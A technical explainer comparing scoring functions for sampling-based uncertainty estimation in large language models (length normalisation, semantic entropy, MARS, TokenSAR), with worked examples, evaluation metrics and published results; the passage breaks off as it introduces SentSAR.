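# Scoring functions for sampling-based uncertainty estimation in large language models, and what repeated sampling costs

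## What is a sampling-based uncertainty estimate, and what does the scoring function do in it?

Uncertainty estimation for large language models assigns a model's answer a number that predicts whether the answer is wrong. When the number is high, a system can decline to answer or pass the question to a human operator. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) introduces the subject with this use. In sampling-based uncertainty estimation, one family of methods, the model answers the same question several times, and a formula computes the number from the spread of the answers, usually together with the probabilities the model gave them.

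Sampling-based uncertainty estimation can detect wrong answers that vary when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. For example, if a user asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may correctly name one variant of the KRAS protein on the first run and name a different variant on the next, although only the random seed has changed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such arbitrary wrong answers confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method does not detect a misconception that the model learned in training and repeats on every run, because the answers agree and the estimated uncertainty is therefore low.

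A *generation* is one complete answer, and the *evaluated answer* is the one the user sees, whose correctness the estimate should predict. A *scoring function* turns an answer's token probabilities, sometimes with other evidence, into a single number called the *answer score*. A higher answer score means more trust in the answer. The *uncertainty score* is the final number for the question or its evaluated answer and, unlike the answer score, a high value means a likely error.

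### From token probabilities to an answer score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens already written, and the decoding program picks one. For a question $x$ and an answer $s$ made of the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_L$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

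$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}, x)$$

No token's probability exceeds one, so extra tokens lower the product of these probabilities. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A five-token answer then has a probability of 0.59, a twenty-token answer 0.12 and a fifty-token answer about 0.005. Ranking answers by this product therefore ranks them to a fair extent by length.

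The usual repair is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in place of their product. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, brought it into uncertainty estimation for models that write token by token, and it has been the standard scoring function since:

$$\tilde{P}(s \mid x) = \left( \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}, x) \right)^{1/L}$$

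This is length-normalised scoring. The logarithm of the score is the average of the token log-probabilities, and the reciprocal of the score is the perplexity. In the example above, all three answers now score 0.9.

A length-normalised score is no longer a probability. Suppose a model can give only three answers. The first is a single token with probability 0.5. The other two share a first token, also with probability 0.5, and each has a second token with probability 0.5. The true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to one. The length-normalised scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) points out that these scores do not form a probability distribution and that earlier work uses them in the entropy formulas anyway.

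The main justification for this step is that it tends to work. Farquhar and colleagues say it has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret it as assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, and whether that is true depends on the task. In their tests, the step made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a paragraph the model is given, where the reference answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions the model answers from memory, where the reference answer is nearly always a word or short phrase.

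Dividing by length can also overcorrect. In *Uncertainty-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics, and fitted a straight line to uncertainty against answer length using 2,000 random items from each dataset. Longer answers looked more uncertain under the raw product but less uncertain under perplexity. This is clearly a bias for translation, where quality hardly varied with length. It is less clear for mathematics, because longer solutions were wrong more often and a good estimate should keep some of that dependence. Vashurin and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the fitted line from each score. Where quality depends on length, they add back a second line fitted to quality against length.

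### From several answers to one uncertainty score

The full procedure has four steps, and the scoring function is the second of them.

First the program samples $K$ answers from the model. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten for sentence-length answers. The temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw, controls how much the answers vary. Answers sampled at a low temperature are nearly identical and reveal little, while those sampled at a high temperature stop making sense. Kuhn and colleagues, using OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, predicted errors best at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, excluded the least likely tokens, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. The answer being evaluated normally comes from a separate run, for which they used a temperature of 0.1 to approximate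 the model's best attempt.

The scoring function then scores each of the sampled answers $s_1, \dots, s_K$. In the standard version, the score of $s_k$ is $\tilde{P}(s_k \mid x)$. The subscript counted tokens above but counts answers here.

The third step groups the answers by meaning. Without it, a model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" appears as uncertain as one that alternates between two cities. The program compares answers using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The program puts the question in front of both, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim and so entails nothing. It compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group when it finds no match. These comparisons take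 little compute relative to generating the answers.

Kuhn and colleagues checked this step by hand on 300 generations from each dataset and found that the NLI model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical strings of words from the paragraph, accuracy fell to 61%. An imperfect judge may also match answer A with B and B with C but not A with C, and then the groups depend on the order of comparison. Farquhar and colleagues, who chose GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the year and others the exact day, and the program put them in separate groups and reported high uncertainty about a correct answer.

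Last comes the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the expected value of $-\ln p$, so an estimate can average that quantity over answers drawn from the model. Applied to the individual answers, without the grouping step, this gives *predictive entropy*:

$$\text{PE}(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \tilde{P}(s_k \mid x)$$

*Semantic entropy* applies the same idea to the groups. The score of a group $C_i$ is the sum of the scores of its members, $\tilde{P}(C_i \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C_i} \tilde{P}(s \mid x)$. Two versions are in use. The one in Kuhn and colleagues takes a plain average over the $M$ groups:

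$$\text{SE}_{\text{avg}}(x) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln \tilde{P}(C_i \mid x)$$

Farquhar and colleagues first divide every group score by the total, so that the results $p_i$ add up to one, and then weight each group by its share:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{wtd}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model gives three answers when asked for the capital of France: "Paris" with a score of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. Predictive entropy counts these as three different answers and comes to $-(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.3 + \ln 0.2)/3 = 1.17$. The NLI model puts the first two in one group with a score of 0.8 and "Lyon" in its own group with 0.2. The plain average over the groups is $-(\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.2)/2 = 0.92$, and the weighted sum is $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.50$.

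Both versions bring the figure down, as they should. But they are different measures, and the gap between them is larger than the shared name suggests. With two groups whose scores add up to one, they even put the cases in opposite orders:

| Scores of the two groups | Plain average | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

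The plain average assigns more uncertainty to a model that puts nine tenths of its weight on one meaning than to a model that splits its weight evenly between two, because a stray answer counts as much as the dominant one and the logarithm of a small score is large in magnitude. Kuhn and colleagues call the plain average an unbiased estimator of the entropy. That would be right for an average over samples, in which a frequent meaning appears many times, but it is hard to see how it holds for an average over distinct groups. Their worked table, with answers at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, uses the weighted sum. Bakman and colleagues define semantic entropy as the plain average, while Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, define it as the weighted sum, so readers comparing "semantic entropy" across papers need to check which formula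 each paper uses.

Dividing by the total also matters because length-normalised scores generally do not add up to one, as they happen to in the Paris example. Ten rewordings of one answer, each with a score of 0.6, form a group with a total score of 6. Treating that total as a probability makes the plain average negative, which is impossible for an entropy. After the division, the group has a share of 1 and the entropy is zero.

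Some model providers don't reveal token probabilities. For those cases, Farquhar and colleagues offer a discrete version, in which a group's share is the fraction of sampled answers that fall into it. In the example, the shares are two thirds and one third, and the entropy is 0.64. This version has no scoring function, so it is a useful baseline for measuring how much a scoring function adds.

All these entropies describe the question, so they don't depend on which answer the user sees. If the evaluated answer were "Lyon", the weighted semantic entropy would still be 0.50. A high value is a sign of error only when the question has one right answer. Tan and colleagues use semantic entropy to measure the breadth of a model's ideas in story writing and practical problem-solving, where ten different continuations may all be good.

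### Judging an uncertainty score

Researchers test an estimate on questions with known answers, checking whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. To illustrate the first two measures, suppose two right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.2 and 0.9, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 1.1.

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four cases form four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, and the wrong one has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. (The sentence in Kuhn and colleagues that defines the measure has right and wrong the other way round.)

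Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for weighted semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping across 30 combinations of model and task, using length-normalised scores for both. Their discrete version did about as well as the weighted one. Kuhn and colleagues also tested a cruder score, the number of groups among ten answers. It reached 0.79 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy, and 0.66 on CoQA, compared with 0.77. Much of these methods' ability to detect errors therefore seems to come from the grouping, while the token probabilities add an amount that varies by dataset. A better scoring function can improve results only within that added amount, unless it makes the probabilities more informative than the plain average does.

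AUROC also depends on the rule for judging whether an answer is correct. Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if its word overlap with the reference passed a fairly lenient threshold. This rule agreed with human judgement for 96% of the answers they checked on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. When they required an exact match on CoQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.67, and its lead over length-normalised predictive entropy fell from 0.014 to 0.002.

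Translations and summaries are better or worse, seldom simply right or wrong, and for them the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is more suitable. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a paper on programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the calculation. Sort the answers by uncertainty, reject the most uncertain ones first, and record the mean quality of the remainder at each rejection rate. The area under that curve is $A_{\text{unc}}$. Compute the same area for rejection in random order and for an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first, and then:

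$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{unc}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that the estimate tends to reject the good answers. In the four cases, rejecting none, one, two and three answers leaves a mean accuracy of 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1. The oracle would get 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, and random rejection would stay at 0.5, so the PRR is 0.57. PRR is still in regular use. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how different sources of uncertainty affect these methods, uses it as the primary metric.

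Both measures look only at the order of the scores. Calibration is a different property, and it concerns a stated confidence between 0 and 1. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_J$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

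$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{|B_j|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j) \bigr|$$

If 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them are right, their accuracy is 0.8. If another 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and 20 are right, their accuracy is 0.5. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recommends the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure always comes from a finite sample.

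A system can do well on ranking or calibration while failing at the other. Halving every confidence a system reports leaves its AUROC and PRR unchanged, because the order of the answers stays the same, but may ruin its calibration. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% for every answer has an ECE of zero, yet its scores can't distinguish one answer from another. An entropy such as 1.17 can't be read as a confidence at all, because confidences run from 0 to 1. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues convert uncertainty scores to confidences in a separate step, which needs a held-out set of answers of known quality. One of their methods sorts these answers into bins by uncertainty score, then gives each new answer a confidence equal to the mean quality in its bin.

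Papers on scoring functions use the word "calibrated" loosely. Bakman and colleagues call a distribution over meanings well calibrated if it gives higher probability to answers that are more likely to be correct. This condition concerns only ranking, so the halved confidences would meet it. Kuhn and colleagues argue that calibration measures are poorly suited to free-form answers, because they would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the correct answer, which nobody can compute.

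### Scoring functions and proper scoring rules

Statisticians use a similar term, "scoring rule", for something different, a function that grades a forecast probability against the actual outcome. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected grade by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score is a proper rule that uses squared error, so a forecast of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The log-likelihood is another, and Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that only the true distribution optimises it in expectation.

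Length-normalised scoring does not take the outcome as an input. The system computes an answer's score before anyone knows whether the answer is true, so the score is the same either way. Bakman and colleagues give the statisticians' definition of "scoring function" in a footnote, which invites confusion because their formula takes only the question and the answer with its token probabilities. A researcher could use a proper scoring rule to grade the confidences that a method produces, but the guarantee that comes with "proper" does not apply to the scoring functions discussed here.

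### What length-normalised scoring misses

Length-normalised scoring gives all tokens in an answer equal weight. Bakman and colleagues show why this is a problem with the question of which planet is the Red Planet and the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", where only the first word answers the question. Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that the model gives "Mars" a probability of 0.3 and each of the six words after it 0.98. The geometric mean is 0.83. The score is high even though the model is very unsure of the planet, because the other six words are easy to predict once "Mars" is in place. MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) and TokenSAR therefore give more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning.

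The other weakness appears when the same model answers in one word. "Mars" alone scores 0.3, nearly three times the score of the longer answer, although the two mean the same thing and reflect the same uncertainty. Grouping adds their scores together, so the model no longer wrongly appears torn between two answers. But it doesn't change the individual scores, so the group's total still depends on whether the samples happened to be wordy or terse. Kuhn and colleagues concede that semantic entropy still gives too much weight to the probabilities of words that are not keywords. Grouping doesn't help a method that relies only on the score of the evaluated answer, because a terse "Mars" keeps its 0.3 even if every other sample says Mars too.

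## What changes when the important words count for more?

MARS and TokenSAR keep the form of length-normalised scoring, but replace its equal exponents, $1/L$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, with a separate weight $w_l$ for each token. The weights in an answer add up to one:

$$\bar{P}(s \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}, x)^{\,w_l}, \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l = 1$$

The logarithm of the score is now a weighted average of the token log-probabilities. The new score still does not penalise long answers for their length, and it can replace the length-normalised score in predictive entropy or semantic entropy without any other change. MARS and TokenSAR differ in how they find the weights.

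### How MARS finds the weights

Bakman and colleagues treat a word as important if the answer stops answering the question without it. They measure this with BERT matching (BEM), an existing model for grading answers. BEM reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and outputs the probability $o$ that the candidate is correct. In MARS, the reference is the language model's full answer, and the candidate is the same answer with a piece masked. The impact of that piece is $1 - o$. If the full answer is "Mars is the Red Planet", masking "Mars" should make $o$ fall towards 0, while masking "is" should leave it near 1.

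The pieces are phrases, because tokens depend on each other. In "Hamlet is written by William Shakespeare", masking "William" leaves "Shakespeare" in place and the answer is still plainly right, so a test of single tokens would make "William" look unimportant. A tagging program first splits the answer into phrases. BEM then tests each phrase $h$ once, and the phrase's tokens share its impact equally. A softmax turns these shares $a_l$ into importance coefficients $u_l$ that add up to one:

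$$a_l = \frac{1 - o_h}{|h|}, \qquad u_l = \frac{e^{a_l/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{a_j/\tau}}$$

Here $|h|$ is the number of tokens in the phrase that contains token $l$, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Bakman and colleagues set to 0.01. At that setting the softmax is close to winner-takes-all. A token whose share is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the other's coefficient. In their sample outputs, "Tokyo" has an importance of 0.994 in "Tokyo is the capital city of Japan", and "Mars" has 0.956 in "It is Mars".

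The published pseudocode divides impact by phrase length before the softmax, so a short word can oddly outweigh a longer phrase with more impact. A three-token name with an impact of 0.9 enters the softmax at 0.3 per token, so a one-token word with an impact of 0.4 would take nearly all the weight.

The last step mixes the importance half and half with equal weighting:

$$w_l = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u_l}{2}$$

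This makes the MARS score the geometric mean of the length-normalised score and a score that uses only the importance coefficients. Every token keeps at least half the weight it has under length normalisation. When an answer is a single phrase, such as "William Shakespeare", all its coefficients are equal and the MARS score is the same as the length-normalised score. The method can therefore only make a difference when the model adds other words around its answer.

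Running BEM once for every phrase is slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter network to imitate the procedure. They collected answers from four language models to about 157,000 questions from the training portions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions (another set of factual questions), and labelled the answers with the slow method. The network takes a question and an answer, and outputs the phrase boundaries and importance coefficients in one pass.

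### How TokenSAR finds the weights

Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, began by measuring where an answer's uncertainty comes from. They sampled ten answers to each CoQA question from OPT-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, and computed each token's relevance to the meaning and its share of the answer's total negative log-probability. Most tokens had low relevance, and together these tokens accounted for most of the uncertainty.

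In one example, the question is about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume, and the answer given is "density of an object". "Density" alone answers the question, yet a token like "of" can be very uncertain, perhaps because the model could just as well have stopped after "density". The CoQA result sums uncertainty over all tokens at each level of relevance, so it partly reflects how common filler words are and doesn't show that a typical filler word is more uncertain than a typical keyword.

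TokenSAR removes one token at a time and measures how much the meaning changes. A sentence-similarity model $g$, which gives a number between 0 and 1, compares the full answer with the shortened one, with the question placed in front of both. The relevance of a token and its weight are:

$$R_l = 1 - \bigl| g(x \cup s,\; x \cup s \setminus \{s_l\}) \bigr|, \qquad w_l = \frac{R_l}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} R_j}$$

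Duan and colleagues define TokenSAR, a measure of uncertainty, as the weighted average of the negative log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, and they average it over the sampled answers. The corresponding score for a single answer is $e$ raised to minus its TokenSAR, which is the product at the start of this section. They also propose SentSAR, which uses the agreement between samples, and SAR, which combines the two.

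Dividing by the sum preserves the ratios between tokens, whereas the MARS softmax exaggerates the differences. In a long answer, filler tokens can therefore together outweigh the keyword. If one token has a relevance of 0.8 and forty others have 0.05 each, the forty add up to 2, and the keyword's weight is 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29.

Bakman and colleagues illustrate this with a 38-token answer to a question about the world's tallest building. Their own method, MARS, puts 84% of the importance on "The Burj Khalifa". TokenSAR puts 15% of the weight on the six tokens of that name, slightly less than under equal weighting, and 19% on "modern engineering and architecture" near the end of the sentence. They picked the example to argue for MARS, so it shows that TokenSAR can fail in this way but not how often it does.

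### The Red Planet example

The table below uses invented numbers to score the answer "Mars is the Red Planet". Both methods use the same importance values here so that only the formulas differ, but in practice the values would differ too.

| Token | Probability | Importance | Weight, length-normalised | Weight, MARS | Weight, TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
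| is | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Red | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Planet | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| **Answer score** | | | **0.80** | **0.62** | **0.48** |

The one-word answer "Mars" would score 0.40 under all three functions, so the gap between the long and short versions of the answer is 0.40 with length normalisation, 0.22 with MARS and 0.08 with TokenSAR.

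If the model is instead sure of the planet but not of the wording, so that "Mars" has 0.90 and "is" has 0.40, the length-normalised score is still 0.80, because the product of the five probabilities is unchanged. MARS gives 0.84 and TokenSAR gives 0.87. Token weights can therefore distinguish doubt about the fact from doubt about the phrasing, which length normalisation cannot do.

### The original results

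Bakman and colleagues tested MARS on five models from 2023: Llama2-7b, its chat version, Mistral-7b, Falcon-7b and Llama2-13b. The questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQA, and the models answered from memory. The entropies used five samples per question ($K = 5$) at a temperature of 0.5, and GPT-3.5 judged whether answers were correct. Replacing the length-normalised score with MARS raised AUROC in all 45 comparisons. The largest gains, in hundredths of AUROC, were 5.8 for the score of the evaluated answer alone, 6.24 for predictive entropy and 1.51 for semantic entropy.

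These are maximum gains. Averages over the five models, computed from the published scores, are smaller and depend heavily on the dataset:

| Average gain from MARS, in AUROC points | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the evaluated answer | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Predictive entropy | 5.1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The gains are smallest on WebQA, the only dataset whose questions weren't used to train the importance network. That may be a coincidence, since the datasets differ in other ways. The prompt also favoured MARS. Its two worked examples were answered in full sentences, such as "The capital city of Australia is Canberra", which encouraged the models to give the kind of answer in which token weights matter.

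Bakman and colleagues' results only loosely support their argument that, with MARS, the estimates that need less computation can compete with semantic entropy. Semantic entropy with plain length-normalised scores beat both of those estimates, even when those used MARS, in all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA with Llama2-7b, MARS raised the AUROC of the single-answer score from 70.18 to 75.06 points, while semantic entropy without MARS reached 81.10.

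About half of that gain came from computing importance for phrases instead of single tokens. With token-level importance, the single-answer score reached 72.53. Semantic entropy reached 81.10 with plain scores, 81.55 with token-level importance and 82.22 with phrase-level importance.

Another test varied how a phrase's importance is divided among its tokens. Giving all of it to the most uncertain token worked about as well as sharing it equally (75.13 against 75.06). Giving it all to the least uncertain token scored 69.92, slightly worse than not using MARS at all. Bakman and colleagues explain this with the example of "Shakespeare", which a model might split into "Shake" and "speare". Once the model has written "Shake", "speare" is almost certain, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the model knows the author.

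MARS did less well in medicine. Bakman and colleagues worked with doctors to select 415 medical exam questions that have a clear answer without multiple-choice options, and tested a 7-billion-parameter model adapted to medicine on them. MARS raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 62.89 to 64.48 points and that of the single-answer score from 62.41 to 62.89. All of these are low. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers need explanations of several sentences, which are poorly suited to probability-based methods. With so few questions, each AUROC has a standard error of nearly three points if about half the answers were right. The improvement could therefore be noise, although comparing two methods on the same questions removes part of the error.

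Duan and colleagues tested TokenSAR on four chat models with 13 or 33 billion parameters (two versions of Vicuna, WizardLM and LLaMA-2-chat), using TriviaQA and a set of science questions called SciQ. They also drew five samples per question, but they counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a threshold. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
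| TokenSAR | 0.678 |
| Predictive entropy, without length normalisation | 0.675 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.644 |

TokenSAR beats semantic entropy by 0.025, but it beats the raw product, the simplest method in the table, by only 0.003. The fairest comparison is probably with length-normalised predictive entropy, whose weights also add up to one, and TokenSAR beats it by 0.034. The raw product did surprisingly well, probably because it gives long answers a higher uncertainty. Long answers overlap less with a short reference, so the correctness rule marks them wrong more often.

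On older models without chat training, by contrast, token weights gained almost nothing over equal weights, and grouping by meaning gained more. In tests on OPT and LLaMA models with a more lenient overlap threshold, TokenSAR averaged 0.715, length-normalised predictive entropy 0.712 and semantic entropy 0.731.

### The re-test inside semantic entropy

Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Not Design, Learn*, put MARS and TokenSAR through the same tests, on newer chat models and again with five samples. Several of them had also worked on MARS, but here it served as a baseline for their new method LARS, a scoring function learned from labelled answers. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA, where "plain" means length-normalised scoring:

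| Model | One answer: plain | One answer: MARS | One answer: TokenSAR | Semantic entropy: plain | Semantic entropy: MARS | Semantic entropy: TokenSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.697 | 0.751 | 0.747 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.796 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.722 | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.813 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.628 | 0.638 | 0.688 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.753 |
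| Llama2-13b | 0.655 | 0.641 | 0.728 | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.806 |

For a single answer, token weights still help. TokenSAR raised the AUROC over plain scoring for every model, by 0.050 on average, and MARS raised it for every model except Llama2-13b. TokenSAR also beat MARS on average, despite its near-uniform weights in the Burj Khalifa example. Inside semantic entropy, the weights make almost no difference. MARS changed the AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.002, and TokenSAR by between +0.001 and +0.006. On Natural Questions, MARS lowered it for four of the five models.

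The token weights make a slightly larger difference when measured by PRR. For semantic entropy with Llama2-7b on TriviaQA, PRR rose from 0.627 with plain scores to 0.645 with MARS and 0.640 with TokenSAR.

The MARS tests and the re-test both include the chat version of Llama2-7b, with the same dataset and number of samples. MARS raised the score for semantic entropy from 0.762 to 0.777 in the original tests, but only from 0.795 to 0.797 in the re-test. The baseline score was 0.033 higher in the re-test, a larger difference than MARS made in either test.

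TokenSAR did no better in other tests. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared 14 methods on question answering, using several language models to judge correctness. TokenSAR was among the best three in 6% of cases, compared with 56% for length-normalised semantic entropy. Over a wider set of tasks, they conclude that adjusting token probabilities by importance seems counterproductive in most settings. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. TokenSAR trailed semantic entropy for every model on two datasets but led for five of the six on a third.

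### Why grouping leaves little to add

When a model answers a question several times, its uncertainty about the keyword already shows in how often the keyword changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model starts its answer with "Mars" with probability 0.6 and "Jupiter" with probability 0.1, and continues with the same "is the Red Planet" as before. Five samples might contain four answers that mean Mars and one that means Jupiter. Counting the answers gives Mars a share of 0.80. Weighting each answer by its length-normalised score raises the share to 0.85, assuming the four Mars answers score alike. Using the MARS weights from the earlier table in the score raises it to 0.91, and using the TokenSAR weights raises it to 0.94.

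The model gives the two planets probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, so Mars's true share is 0.86. Counting samples gets close to this share without using token probabilities. Weighting the tokens overestimates it, because the probability of "Mars" has already determined how many samples give that answer, and a heavy weight on that token counts the same evidence again.

Predictive entropy also uses five samples but doesn't compare them with each other. Five answers that all name Mars get the same predictive entropy as five that name different planets if their token probabilities are the same. The keyword's probability is then the main evidence of doubt about the fact, so diluting it with filler makes the score much less reliable. This fits the MARS results, where predictive entropy improved far more than semantic entropy.

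Bakman and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues both use the plain-average version of semantic entropy. If five answers each score 0.80, this entropy is 1.61 higher when the answers form five groups than when they form one. Replacing each 0.80 with the MARS score of 0.62 raises the entropy by only 0.26. In the weighted version, multiplying all the scores by the same factor has no effect.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tested the number of groups alone as a score. For Llama2-7b on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.792, compared with 0.795 for semantic entropy, so a better weighting had almost no room to improve the result.

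This can't be the whole explanation. For Mistral-7b, counting groups of answers reached only 0.757 and semantic entropy reached 0.810, so the probabilities did matter. Yet weighting them with MARS brought no improvement, and TokenSAR added only 0.003. One possible reason is that the number of groups among five answers can take only five values, which leaves many questions tied. Token probabilities break the ties, and unweighted probabilities may do that about as well as weighted ones.

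### Where token weights still help, and where they fall short

Token weights matter most when there is only one answer to score, or when the scoring method doesn't compare the samples with each other. They may also make it easier to choose a cut-off above which a system rejects answers. AUROC doesn't measure this benefit because it uses no cut-off. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose cut-offs on one dataset to catch a given share of wrong answers, then applied them to another. When they moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, the share of errors caught missed its target by 9.3 percentage points on average with length-normalised scoring and by 2.5 with MARS. MARS had no such advantage with GPT-4o-mini, where it missed by 4.6 points and length-normalised scoring missed by 3.5.

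Even for one answer, better weights can't make a weighted average capture how one token affects the meaning of another, because the average treats each token's probability separately. Yaldiz and colleagues give the example "The tallest building in the world might be Burj Khalifa". The model may give both "might" and "Burj Khalifa" a high probability, although "might" expresses doubt about the name that follows.

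The probabilities of the important tokens can also be misleading. Yaldiz and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-chat was about equally accurate on TriviaQA questions about people and about dates, but gave higher probabilities to the dates. Giving those tokens more weight carries this bias into the score.

Both methods are also limited by the auxiliary models that produce their weights, which were built mainly for English. Yaldiz and colleagues translated TriviaQA and measured predictive entropy with Llama3-8b. MARS raised the AUROC from 0.747 to 0.801 in English, but only from 0.692 to 0.695 in Turkish. TokenSAR reached 0.720 in Turkish, so its similarity model seems to have transferred better.

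Researchers still use MARS as published. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what language models know back to their training data, uses it to measure uncertainty. Others keep the weighting but find the important tokens differently. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trains a text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, to place right and wrong answers far apart. The encoder has to give long vectors to the tokens that carry the factual claim to do this, so the length of a token's vector can serve as its weight. The method averages the entropy across token positions using these weights, and it needs only one generation.

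In some tasks, the output format shows which tokens matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) deals with models that call software functions by writing commands in a fixed syntax. It scores only the tokens at which the model makes a choice that could be wrong, such as whether to call a function, which one, and with what values, and leaves out brackets and other symbols that the syntax requires. This method needs no similarity model or masking, but it requires a new extraction program for each command format.

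## How can agreement between the samples be built into the score?

Semantic entropy treats agreement as all or nothing, because two answers either belong to the same group or they don't. This works reasonably well for short answers, but long answers can share most of their meaning without entailing each other, and the NLI model is less reliable on them. Duan and colleagues checked the model's judgements by hand on 120 questions whose answers averaged more than 20 tokens, and found about 36.7% undesirable. Kuhn and colleagues had found an error rate of 5 to 7% on short answers.

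SentSAR, SAR and CoCoA measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. They use this similarity in the formula that turns probabilities into an uncertainty score.

### SentSAR

Duan and colleagues developed SentSAR in much the same way as TokenSAR. Using the same CoQA samples, they found that the answers least similar to the others contributed significantly more to predictive entropy than answers that closely resembled the others. Predictive entropy counts these dissimilar answers in full, no matter how little they resemble the other samples.

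SentSAR gives each answer its own probability plus a share of every other answer's probability, in proportion to how similar the two are:

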